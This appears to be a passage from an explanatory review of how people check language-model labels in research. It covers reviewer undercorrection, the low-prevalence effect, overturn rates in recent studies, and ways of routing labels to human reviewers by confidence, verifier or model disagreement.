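The text doesn't give overall rates, but they can be estimated. If each of the four wrong figures was a different kind of error, undercorrection averaged about 33%. With an overall accuracy of about 67%, overcorrection must also have been about 33%. Most of the overcorrection came from the BlackBerry figure, and the rate on the other two correct figures was only about 10%. In a test with only seven items, a single confusing one can dominate the result.

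The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors came from trusting the AI. Someone who doesn't understand a rule may make the same mistake without the AI. Reviewers took an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so time spent didn't indicate which figures were wrong.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

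### Effort, first impressions and bonuses

Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors, as the principle of saving effort predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Some may have looked for the right value and found that the AI's figure was correct.

Participants made fewer corrections when they had to type them, both in the simple comparison in the paper's text and in its regressions. The two analyses differ on accuracy. In the simple comparison, accuracy was 68% when participants had to type corrections and 66% when they didn't, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). In the regressions, which adjust for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy didn't change significantly. Neither analysis suggests that the extra work made the final labels less accurate overall.

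Early errors had no clear effect. Participants who started with three wrong figures treated the next seven much like those who started with three correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have already held firm beliefs about AI, or judged each table separately. Another possibility is that the two groups' impressions soon converged, because four of the next seven figures were wrong for everyone.

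The bonus made no meaningful difference either, but it was small. A one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75 added an average of 7.5p to a payment of £1.95. A bonus also can't help someone who doesn't understand the rule. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when people looked for objects in pictures, offering unequal rewards for different targets helped them spot the rare ones, although rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

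Ten tables may be too few to show the effects of boredom. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), the dissertation that includes this experiment, also describes a study in which annotators became slightly less likely to mark statements as hateful or offensive as the task went on.

### Sceptical and trusting reviewers

A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjusting for the other factors in the regressions. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half of those who had. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so another trait associated with scepticism could explain the link.

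It doesn't follow that researchers should always hire sceptics. In this experiment, rejecting every figure would have given an accuracy of 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every figure, so a habit of objecting paid off. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and that matters more when the model is good. Here are two invented reviewers:

| | Sceptical | Trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Undercorrection | 25% | 40% |
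| Overcorrection | 15% | 8% |
| Final error if four labels in seven start out wrong | 21% | 26% |
| Final error if one label in 20 starts out wrong | 16% | 10% |

The sceptic does better than the other reviewer with the bad labels but worse with the good ones. In the last row, both reviewers end up with more errors than they started with.

### When errors are rare

Most researchers wouldn't use a model that was wrong more than half the time, so their reviewers see errors much less often than Beck's participants did. Psychologists have studied the effect of rare targets in visual search, where people look for something such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

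This is called the low-prevalence effect, and training doesn't remove it. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also affects radiologists and airport security staff and has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only one, which mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

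Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people require before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects stays about the same. People who require more evidence miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. In label review, they would undercorrect more and overcorrect less. Wandering attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, identify it as the main cause of misses, which fits the lapses that Fort and Sagot's annotators described.

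Adding reviewers can make the problem worse. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because a majority vote helps only if the typical voter is right more often than wrong.

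These results may not apply to label review, because reviewers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which the effect appeared only when people got such feedback after each decision. But the students in the cell experiment got no feedback during the main task either. The researchers had told them how rare the cancerous cells were, and that may have been enough to produce the effect. A reviewer who knows that a model is 98% accurate also knows that errors are rare.

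The evidence from text labels is mixed. In Fort and Sagot's experiment, the annotators removed about three-quarters of the weak tagger's errors, but only 50% and 19% of the strong tagger's. These figures assume each tagger was as accurate on these sentences as on the larger set. But in the Swedish census, verifiers removed a larger share of the rare household errors than of the common industry errors.

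Difficulty can explain both results. Household codes were easy to check, while the few mistakes a strong tagger makes are probably hard to spot. As models improve, their errors may therefore become both rarer and harder to spot, and both changes may increase undercorrection. A model that no longer miscopies digits could still misapply a rule, the kind of error that Beck's participants usually missed.

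### What happens as models improve

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking highly accurate output can take more effort, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. That is plausible if someone has to find nearly every error, but it doesn't mean that better models lead to worse final labels. In the visual search experiment, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so the number of missed targets per 1,000 images fell from 35 to 3.

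A reviewer may even have good reason to check less. In Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a mathematical model describes someone checking an AI's draft, which contains at most one important error. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking would cost more than it is likely to save. At that point, the chance that the draft still contains an error is:

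q† = κ / (c − r)

In this formula, *c* is the cost of an error that slips through and *r* is the cost of repairing one, both in minutes. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a better AI saves time without reducing the number of errors that slip through. This changes only when the AI's error rate falls below q†, where checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with later, which gives these results:

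| AI's error rate | Time spent checking | Undercorrection | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 minutes | 4% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

Undercorrection rises steeply, but the final drafts never get worse. This depends on the reviewer knowing the AI's true error rate. Lijo tested an AI reviewer with both false and true error rates. When told that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts. When told the true rate, it let none through. People may respond differently, but a reviewer who has read an optimistic accuracy figure could also check too little.

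If reviewers miss a larger share of errors as a model improves, the overturn rate also exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 30% to 50%. If reviewers never change a correct label, the overturn rate falls from 14% to 1%, a fourteenfold drop, although the error rate fell only tenfold.

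## How often reviewers change model labels in recent papers

Most researchers check a batch of the model's labels themselves rather than planting errors to test their reviewers. They report how many labels they disagree with, often in an appendix. In ten such checks from 2025 and 2026, people changed or disputed from about 4% to more than 40% of the labels. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose the items and who reviewed them.

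### Ten checks side by side

The models in these papers labeled very different material. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), three models coded Reddit posts about AI companions, and one of the researchers coded 125 of the posts without seeing the models' codes. In *IncompeBench*, Clavié, Turner and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro rate how well pieces of music fitted search requests such as "upbeat jazz with piano". Three people, one of them a professional musician, then judged 385 of these music-request pairs without seeing the model's ratings. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to look for six themes in emails about software projects, and one of the researchers reread 360 passages in which the model had found a theme.

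*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) tested models that mark errors and propaganda techniques in texts, and the researchers judged 216 of the marks. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviews research on student evaluations of teaching. An automated pipeline proposed a classification for each study, and one researcher checked 60 borderline cases.

| Study | Task | Number reviewed | Label visible? | How researchers chose the items | Share changed or disputed |
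|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Steps in AI agents' reasoning | 2,710 verdicts by three experts | Yes | All labels in 25 representative records | 4.3% |
| Rosenbusch | Behaviour and traits of film characters | 100 | Yes | At random | 5% |
| Clavié and colleagues | Fit between music and a request | 385 | No | Spread across the four ratings | About 8% |
| *Me and My Bot* | Content of Reddit posts | 125 posts | No | Extra posts on which the models disagreed | About 13% |
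| Wu and colleagues | Errors in answers to logic problems | 64 | Yes | Three wrong answers for every right one | 16% |
| Madhusudan and colleagues | Whether answers about Indian customs match | Every case | Yes | No selection | 7.6–28.9% |
| Langner and colleagues | Emotions in Polish texts | 40 texts, 24 labels each | First yes, then no | Selection method not described | 20–30%, slightly more when hidden |
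| Dunivin and colleagues | Themes in emails | 360 | Yes, with the model's reasons | At random, 60 per theme, only where the model had found the theme | 28% |
| *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* | Performance measures used in published studies | 60 | Apparently not | Borderline cases | 32%, and another 40% in part |
| *LLMs as Span Annotators* | Errors and propaganda in texts | 216 | Yes | 18 per model and task | 41%, and another 9% in part |

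Two of the rates are calculated from published figures. The 8% for music is an average over the four ratings, and the 28% for emails combines the six themes, which had about 100 rejected labels in total. "Disputed" is often more accurate than "changed", because a reviewer's disagreement doesn't always change the data. Wu and colleagues kept GPT-6 Astra's original labels in all their published counts, even where their reviewer wanted to correct them.

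Only one row, the one on Indian customs, concerns answers that people gave to a researcher's questions. Other studies of free-text answers leave out the overturn rate or use methods that don't produce one. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, the coders and GPT-5 invented their own categories, so there was no shared set of labels to overturn. All the coders said that GPT-5's coding reflected their categories, although the two sets differed noticeably. Reviewers can therefore all approve a model's coding even when they would have sorted the answers differently.

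Some researchers have the data to calculate an overturn rate but don't publish one. Dhar and colleagues recorded every correction they made to the models' tags for 257 papers and the reason for it, but they don't report how many tags changed. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a researcher checked a model's codes for conversations and added any it had missed. The final codes had a kappa of 0.87 with the model's, but readers can't convert this into an overturn rate without knowing how common each code was.

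### Why an average would mean nothing

Reviewers can reject the same model labels at very different rates. In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, two of the experts checked the same 433 labels, each of which described how one step in an agent's reasoning related to another. One expert rejected 12.9% of the labels (about 56) and the other rejected 0.2% (about one).

The share of labels found to be wrong depends just as much on which ones are checked. Dunivin and colleagues checked an equal number of passages for each theme, but GPT-4o found some themes far more often than others, and the common ones had fewer errors. Weighting each theme by how often GPT-4o found it lowers the share of wrong positive labels from 28% to about 21%. Those wrong labels make up only about 3% of all GPT-4o's yes-or-no decisions, because most of the decisions were "no". All three figures describe the same labels,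 and none includes the themes that GPT-4o missed.

Some researchers deliberately check more of the hard cases. The 13% figure for Reddit posts probably overstates disagreement on ordinary posts, because the sample included extra posts on which the three models had disagreed. The 60 borderline cases in the review of teaching research are a more extreme example. The review describes them as a test of whether its codebook was ambiguous and warns against treating the result as a measure of accuracy.

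When a label is rare, researchers also add extra responses with that label to the sample that people check. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether AI-written scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer. A model labeled only 10.3% of people's open-ended responses "crystallized". A random sample of 200 would have contained only about 20 of these, so the researchers drew 100 responses at random and added another 100 that included extra "crystallized" ones. Two people coded all 200 without seeing the model's labels. The study reports agreement on the random 100 separately because choosing responses by the model's label can make the model look more reliable than it is.

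Suppose a model gives 10% of replies a certain label. People confirm 90% of those, and find that 5% of the other replies should have had the label too. In a random sample, people dispute 5.5% of the model's decisions and kappa is 0.74. If the researcher instead selects equal numbers of replies with and without the label, the same labels look worse by the dispute rate, which rises to 7.5%, but better by kappa, which rises to 0.85.

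The studies also differ in how they treat partial agreement. The reviewers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* considered 9.2% of the models' marks partly correct, so the disputed share is 41% if those marks count as correct and 50% if they don't. Rosenbusch counted five film annotations against the model, four of which were only "questionable".

Most of these checks also ignore omissions. Rosenbusch had a model annotate *Pride and Prejudice* twice, once split into 61 chapters and once into 343 short sections. The model made 578 annotations in the first run and 1,981 in the second, but a check of 50 from each found little difference in accuracy. An overturn rate based on those checks would have been about the same for both runs, so it would not have shown that the first produced far fewer annotations.

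### Comparisons that work

The rates are more useful for comparisons within a study, where the reviewer and the method stay the same. In the emails, the same reviewer rejected 5 of GPT-4o's 60 labels for corporate involvement and 32 of 60 for mentor engagement. The 95% intervals, 4% to 18% and 41% to 65%, are far apart, so GPT-4o was clearly much worse at labeling mentor engagement.

Comparing two versions of a prompt is also reasonable if the reviewers apply the same standard to both. Two experts working with Ríos-García and colleagues revised the definitions in their prompt after reading the model's labels for 50 training records. The share of labels that experts rejected fell from 10.7% to 4.3% in the later check.

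Reviewing some human labels in the same way also helps. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, the researchers judged 45.3% of 108 crowdworker marks correct, compared with 49.5% of the models' marks. This changes the meaning of the high dispute rate in the table, because the crowdworkers had passed a qualification test and still did no better than the models. The comparison isn't exact, since the human marks all came from an error-finding task, while some of the models' marks came from a propaganda task. Even without that difference, the samples would be too small to distinguish 45% from 50%.

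The figure was 5% for film characters, where the label was visible, and 8% for music, where it was hidden. The tasks, models, reviewers and samples also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to anchoring.

### The sentiment study as evidence against strong anchoring

Langner and colleagues ran the only one of the ten checks in which the same people worked both with and without the model's labels. Agreement with the model was 70–80% when people could see the labels, and only slightly lower after the team hid them.

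The anchoring effect seems to have been much smaller than the 16-percentage-point gap among TREC's trained assessors or the 19-point gap among the education analysts. A change that large would have lowered agreement to around 60%, too big a drop to call slight. The effect was small even though the task should have made anchoring easy, since annotators had to decide which of 24 emotions and other qualities a text might evoke, with no definitions and with instructions to go by intuition.

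Forty texts is a small sample, but with 24 labels per text, each annotator made 960 decisions. If decisions about the same text have a correlation of 0.1, those 960 carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. If the blind round was the same size, the difference between the two conditions can be measured to within about seven percentage points. The study could easily have missed a drop of five points, but it would probably have detected a drop of 16.

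A more serious weakness is that the study had only two annotators, who may be unusually independent. They also saw the model's labels first, so they may have picked up its habits before working alone, which would make the difference between the rounds look smaller. Langner and colleagues don't give an exact figure for the blind round, but they report agreement on the labels that at least one side applied. The annotators matched the model (0.82 and 0.80) slightly more closely than they matched each other (0.79). Mild anchoring could produce this pattern, but so could a model whose judgements fall between those of the two people. The study is still good evidence that visible labels don't always have a strong effect, even on a vague task.

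### Six reasons for changing a label

Few papers count the reasons for their reviewers' changes, but the explanations they give fall into six groups.

| Reason | Example | Is the model at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague category definition | Annotators interpret the label "no regression" in two ways | Often not |
| Over-inclusive labelling | Irrelevant music gets the rating "tangentially relevant" | Usually |
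| Missing context | A passage mentions "Miss Bennet", and the novel has several | Partly, since the researcher chose what it could see |
| Inference beyond the text | An email says that the writer is a mentor, and the model takes this as a comment on the quality of the mentoring | Usually |
| Unused label options | The model never chooses "degraded" | Yes, if the label ever applies |
| Reviewer slip | A person matches "Alarm" in a car advert to a power socket | No |

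Over-inclusive labelling is the clearest pattern in the music study. People disputed only 1% of the pairs that Gemini rated 0 (irrelevant), but 17% of those it rated 1 (tangentially relevant), and they nearly always lowered the 1 to a 0. The paper's breakdown of these corrections can't be exact, because it reports that about 0.5% of them raised a 1 to a 3. That would require at least 200 corrections, more than a sample of 385 pairs could contain at this error rate. The direction of the corrections is still clear, and Clavié and colleagues responded by publishing a second version of their collection that leaves out every rating of 1. A survey researcher could likewise leave out answers in a category such as "possibly mentions cost".

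Missing context often results from splitting a long text to fit the model. In the *Pride and Prejudice* test, the program suggested merging the entries for "Miss Bennet" with those for Jane Bennet, which looked risky because Jane has sisters. Rosenbusch checked the text and found that all three entries did refer to Jane, but a reviewer who saw only the name would have had good reason to reject the merge.

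Reviewers tend to object more often to labels that require more inference. The experts working with Ríos-García and colleagues rejected about 3% of the labels for single steps, such as "hypothesis" or "test", and about 6% of those for the relationship between two steps. The TREC organisers also found that people considered some of the model's conclusions from passages unwarranted.

### What went wrong with the emails

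Dunivin and colleagues studied emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects. They wanted to know what reasons members gave when discussing whether a new project had done well enough to finish its probationary period. GPT-4o did well in a first test on 120 emails that two experts had coded, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 1.00. When it coded all 3,149 emails, it found several themes more often than the researchers had expected from that test.

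One of the researchers therefore reread 60 positive passages for each theme and found two kinds of error. In the first, GPT-4o misread the theme's definition, often by ignoring an explicit exclusion. In the second, the writer discussed a criterion without applying it to the project, for example by asking whether a supposed rule was really Apache policy.

| Theme | Labels rejected | Misread definition | Debate about a criterion |
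|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate involvement | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| Community vitality | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 20% | 12% |
| Technical and market | 47% | 45% | 3% |
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 52% | 7% |

Based on the percentages, about 82 of the 100 rejected labels involved misread definitions and 30 involved debates, including 12 that involved both errors.

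For mentor engagement, the codebook given to GPT-4o excluded passages that mentioned a mentor's view without evaluating the mentoring, but GPT-4o often counted them anyway. These were clear model errors that combined over-inclusive labelling with inference beyond the text.

The debates are harder to attribute to model error. They were scarce in the first test, and the researchers had treated them as unusual cases. After seeing how common they were, the researchers tightened the codebook to require a claim about the project itself and corrected some of their own earlier labels to match. About 18 of the 100 rejections rest on this distinction alone, and in those cases GPT-4o had followed the earlier rule.

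The reviewer judged each label from the passage itself and used GPT-4o's reasons only to find the relevant words and classify the error. Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons may still have influenced the decisions. If the reasons did, the true error rate is probably higher than 28%.

The researchers then wrote a second prompt that described both errors, and had GPT-4o review its own positive labels for the four worst themes. The published scores imply that, for mentor engagement, it accepted 5 of the 32 wrong labels and rejected 7 of the 28 correct ones. For policy compliance, it accepted 5 of the 12 wrong labels and rejected none of the correct ones. These results may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy as a reviewer, because the researchers had used the same passages to identify the errors described in the prompt. The F1 score for mentor engagement rose from 0.55 to 0.79 in estimates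 that also used a new random sample of 150 emails.

### A model that used three labels out of five

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, replaced their model annotator. They were studying Minerva-7B, a small Italian language model that often accepts a falsehood hidden in a question, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" For 25 questions where this had happened, they altered the model's internal calculations to suppress the false idea. As a control, they made a random alteration of the same size. Annotators then labelled each answer as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct, without knowing which alteration had produced it.

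In the first round, the annotators were a person and a language model. Across 50 answers, the model never chose "degraded" or "already correct". Davide and Collovà interpreted this as a systematic difference in how the model used the scale, and brought in a second person. Of the two people who did the final annotation, one used four of the labels and the other used five.

| | Person and model | Two people |
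|---|---|---|
| Kappa, five labels | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Kappa, corrected or not | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Answers corrected by the targeted alteration | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Answers corrected by the random alteration | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Agreement improved on the five-label scale but fell on the simpler question of whether the answer was corrected, which the study's conclusion depends on. With so few answers, either change could be due to chance. The paper also gives the new five-label kappa as 0.45 in one place, which would make the improvement very small.

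The final results list three degraded answers and none that were already correct, unless the researchers counted those as unchanged. The model's failure to use these two labels can therefore explain only a few of the disagreements. It would matter much more in a survey where the unused label was "refuses to answer" or "don't know", because the results would show that nobody had given that response. Researchers can spot the problem before any review by counting how often the model uses each label.

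The human annotators also had trouble with one of the labels. They sometimes took "no regression", the original name for "already correct", to mean that the answer had got no worse. Davide and Collovà renamed the label and wrote three rules for settling disagreements. Even after the model was dropped, the two people agreed on which of the five labels to use for only 68% of the answers to the targeted alteration, so the scale itself was hard to apply.

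### When the person made the mistake

Disagreement with a model can also reveal human errors. In *Auto-Features* (2026), people matched phrases in car adverts to a list of features, and a model later labelled the same 5,440 records. Kappa with the model was 0.23 for one annotator and 0.03 for a short pilot session, compared with 0.64 between people. The researchers read all 30 records from that annotator and the pilot session and found that the task had been misunderstood in both cases. For example, the phrase "Alarm" was matched to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

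The manual check justifies the researchers' decision to replace all 30 human labels with the model's. The human annotators' overall kappa with the model then rose from 0.687 to 0.693, but this increase doesn't support the decision, because the researchers had removed people for disagreeing with the model and substituted the model's labels. Their preregistered rule wouldn't have removed anyone, because it also required poor agreement with other people, and too few records had a second human label.

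Human annotators miss labels more often than they apply wrong ones. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* labelled more than 10,000 texts, and researchers later re-examined some of those on which a model had disagreed. For eight of the nine labels, more than 90% of the annotators' original uses were right, but for most labels they had found only around half of the texts that should have had them. These figures understate the annotators' overall accuracy because the researchers re-examined only disputed texts. They still suggest that when a model adds a label that a person left out, the person should reread the text before rejecting it.

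*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to separate these cases. Two people read a document, a statement about it and a model's reasoning, and each decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the researchers concluded that the original dataset label was wrong. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, they counted a model failure. They classed the remaining cases as ambiguous, but only after checking that neither person had made a mistake. They revised 65 annotations across 106 cases after a second round of checks, without which many simple mistakes could have been classed as ambiguity.

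## Choosing which labels people check and what they see

Checking every label uses up much of the time a model saves, so many researchers have people check only some labels. A small amount of review can remove many errors if it covers most of the wrong labels. Choosing labels for review in this way is called routing.

As before, *e* is the model's error rate and *u* is undercorrection, here among the labels that people read. Let *k* be the share of wrong labels that reach a person. If reviewers never change a correct label, the remaining error is:

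R = e(1 − k) + eku

Suppose a model gets 10% of labels wrong, 60% of the wrong ones reach a reviewer, and the reviewer misses 30% of those. Then 5.8% of the final labels are wrong: 4 percentage points are labels that nobody checked, and 1.8 are labels that the reviewer approved. Choosing better which labels to check reduces the unchecked errors, and changing what the reviewer sees can reduce the approved ones.

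### Routing by confidence

The simplest signal is how sure the model says it is. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, used this signal on clarification questions, which search engines show when a request is ambiguous. Crowdworkers had already rated 1,034 of these questions from 1 to 5 in several ways. The procedure has five steps:

1. People label a random 10% of the items.
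2. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Command R+ and Mistral 7B) label the same items, and each states its confidence as a percentage.
3. A majority vote picks the label. A program averages the four confidence scores and calculates their standard deviation, which measures how far apart they are.
4. The researchers try many cut-offs for both numbers. They keep the pair that needs the least human work while the final labels still reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 with the human ones.
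5. The models label the remaining items. A label stands if the average confidence is high and the four scores are close together, and people label everything else.

For ratings of which question people preferred, the cut-offs were an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 14. Human work fell by 45% on this task and by 24–30% on the other four. Weighted kappa was between 0.76 and 0.85, while no single model scored above 0.38.

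Much of that improvement was built into the test. Tavakoli and Zamani didn't recruit new reviewers. Wherever the rule called for a person, they inserted the crowd's existing label, and then they scored the result against the same crowd labels. Every reviewed item therefore counted as correct. The accuracy of the accepted labels can be estimated from the published counts of matches and mismatches:

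| Rating | Accepted without review | Accepted labels that matched the crowd's |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 45% | about 49% |
| Overall quality | 26% | about 47% |
| Order of the options | 30% | about 40% |
| Diversity of the options | 24% | about 32% |
| Coverage of possible meanings | 26% | about 29% |

At least half of the accepted labels differed from the crowd's, although most were only one point off. GPT-4o alone matched the crowd on 36% of all items, so the confidence rule doesn't seem to have selected the easier items. The ratings are subjective and the models are old, but the example shows why researchers should score the accepted labels separately.

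The rule can also accept a label when the models disagree, because the standard deviation measures only how much their confidence varies. If the four models rate an item 2, 2, 4 and 5, each with 90% confidence, the rule accepts the 2.

### Errors that the model is sure about

If reviewers check only low-confidence labels, they never see the model's high-confidence errors. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether better prompts can fix such errors. They used nine models to identify toxic, hateful or offensive comments in five collections, each with its own definition of the category. They started with prompts that only named the category, then added the definition, some examples or both. They also tested prompts optimised by a program.

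The better prompts corrected 34.8% of the original errors. They corrected 51.8% of the errors made at 60–70% confidence, where they worked best, but only 20.8% of those made above 90% confidence. In a separate test, the models received examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. Together, these steps corrected 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the confident ones.

A better prompt therefore tends not to fix confident errors, and confidence-based routing also keeps human reviewers from seeing them. Some of these apparent errors may instead be mistakes in the reference labels.

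A model's confidence also doesn't show whether it was given a bad definition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, a summary of the same research, gives the example "you are awful at this", which an online game might count as toxic but which isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. Casanova and colleagues deliberately gave models definitions from the wrong collection. One narrow definition of hate speech changed 23.1% of the models' original labels. Accuracy was 78.5% with that definition and 82.0% with the right ones, but average confidence was 88.1% in both cases.

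A survey codebook can cause the same problem. If its definition of "pet" mentions only dogs and cats, a model might label every answer about a parrot "other" with high confidence. Reviewers would then never see those answers, so nobody would notice that the definition was too narrow.

Choosing labels for review by low confidence has a different drawback, because it can send reviewers items with no clear answer. The errors with the lowest confidence were mostly on fragments from game chats, such as "noob" and "bot", whose meaning depended on messages the model couldn't see. A reviewer who gets only the same fragment may not be able to label it either.

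### Routing with a trained verifier

A separate program can look for signs of error that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. A language model labelled each text and explained its choice, a trained verifier program scored the label, and people relabelled the items with the lowest scores.

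According to Megagon Labs, the company research group behind the study, the verifier used 150 features. Seventy described the text, such as how readable it was. Seven described the label, including the model's internal score for it, and 73 described the explanation, including whether it gave enough support for the label. The researchers compared the 100, 200 or 300 labels that the verifier rated least likely to be correct with those chosen using only the model's internal scores, and found that the verifier was better at finding wrong labels.

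A verifier can catch an error made with high confidence if the text or the explanation contains signs of it. But it has to learn from labels that people have already marked as right or wrong, so it may miss kinds of error that are missing from those examples.

### Routing by disagreement

Researchers can also run two models and send people only the items on which the models differ. Yi (2026) used this method in *Double Triangle Annotation* to copy names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906.

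Two models from different companies read each page. When they produce the same text for a field, the program accepts it. Otherwise a person looks at the scanned page and both versions, with the differing characters highlighted, and decides. Another pair of models goes through the same process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

On a test page with 380 fields, 70 fields from one pair of models and 100 from the other went to a person, and 16 went to the final reviewer. The final text had a word error rate of 0.3%, compared with 4.4% to 14.1% for the individual models.

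The method relies on models making different mistakes. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL had error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, so both would be wrong about 0.4% of the time. They would produce the same wrong text even less often.

But a badly printed word can lead several readers to the same mistake. A hyphenated line break split the surname "Taibout" after "Tai". Claude and Qwen both read "Taitbout", so the program accepted it. In the other pair, Llama also read "Taitbout" and Grok read "Taihout". The person who settled that disagreement chose "Taitbout". This matched the first pair's answer, so the mistake never reached the final reviewer.

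Survey labels have less protection than copied text. A name can be misread in many ways, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong will always agree. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 such labels wrong, and a person who never makes a mistake settles their disagreements:

| | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 850 |
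| Both models wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Models disagree, so a person decides | 180 | 100 |
| Model A's labels overturned | 90 of 180 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Error rate among accepted labels | 1.2% | 5.6% |

When the models share errors, fewer labels need review, but five times as many wrong labels are accepted without review. The overturn rate is 50% in both cases because exactly one model is wrong whenever the two disagree on a yes-or-no label, and in this example each is wrong equally often. The rate would still be 50% if every accepted label were correct.

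The same problem affects routing by confidence or with a verifier, so researchers also need to check some of the accepted labels. Yi had people check one accepted field from each of 60 columns, and they found no errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the error rate could still be up to about 5%.

Those 60 columns were also easier than average. Yi started with 210 and removed the rest because the models agreed too little or the layout was unusual. The two pairs of models agreed on 75% and 80% of fields in the full set, compared with 86% and 88% in the remaining 60 columns.

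*WhoSaidIt* compared a model's labels with older human ones and selected texts for relabelling, with about two disagreements for every agreement. Including agreements made it possible to find cases where the model and the original annotator had chosen the same wrong label.

Agreement between models isn't always a bad sign, because both may be right. In *Auto-Features*, the study of car adverts, Gemini 3.6 Flash matched phrases to a list of features. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra then checked 1,445 of these matches and rejected 1.5% and 2.3% respectively. Both models rejected 17 of the same matches, when at most one would be expected if their verdicts were unrelated. All 17 were real mistakes, such as linking "Speed Limiter" to cruise control.

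If researchers sent people every match that either model rejected, reviewers would read only about 38 of the 1,445. That could be a very efficient use of their time, but they wouldn't find features that Gemini had missed.

### Showing labels and explanations

Researchers also have to decide what to show the person checking a label. Wang and colleagues tested three displays with crowdworkers: the text alone, the text with the model's label, and the text with the model's label and explanation. In one task, the crowdworkers decided whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and in the other they identified the position a text took on an issue.

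On the sentence task, people were most accurate when they saw both the model's label and its explanation. On the other task, what they saw made no significant difference. Seeing more of the model's output helped people when the model was right, but seeing a wrong label made them less accurate, with or without the explanation. Megagon Labs concludes that researchers should decide carefully when to show explanations.

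These results create a problem for routing. A good routing system mostly sends people labels that are wrong, so showing them the model's label can make them less accurate on the doubtful labels, even if it would help them in a review of all the labels. Suppose that seeing the model's label makes people 10 percentage points more accurate when it is right and 15 points less accurate when it is wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, showing them raises accuracy by 7.5 points. If 60% are wrong, as they might be after effective routing, showing them lowers accuracy by 5 points.

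### Protecting the reviewer's own judgement

One solution is to show people the model's label only after they have decided. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* worked this way to avoid anchoring. A senior expert then audited some labels at random and reviewed selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

The annotator's original decision remains independent, so researchers can use it to measure agreement with the model. If they also record any later change, they can count how often seeing the model's label changed an annotator's mind, and have another person judge whether those changes were improvements. However, every decision takes as long as it would without a model, so delayed disclosure makes most sense for a small set of difficult items.

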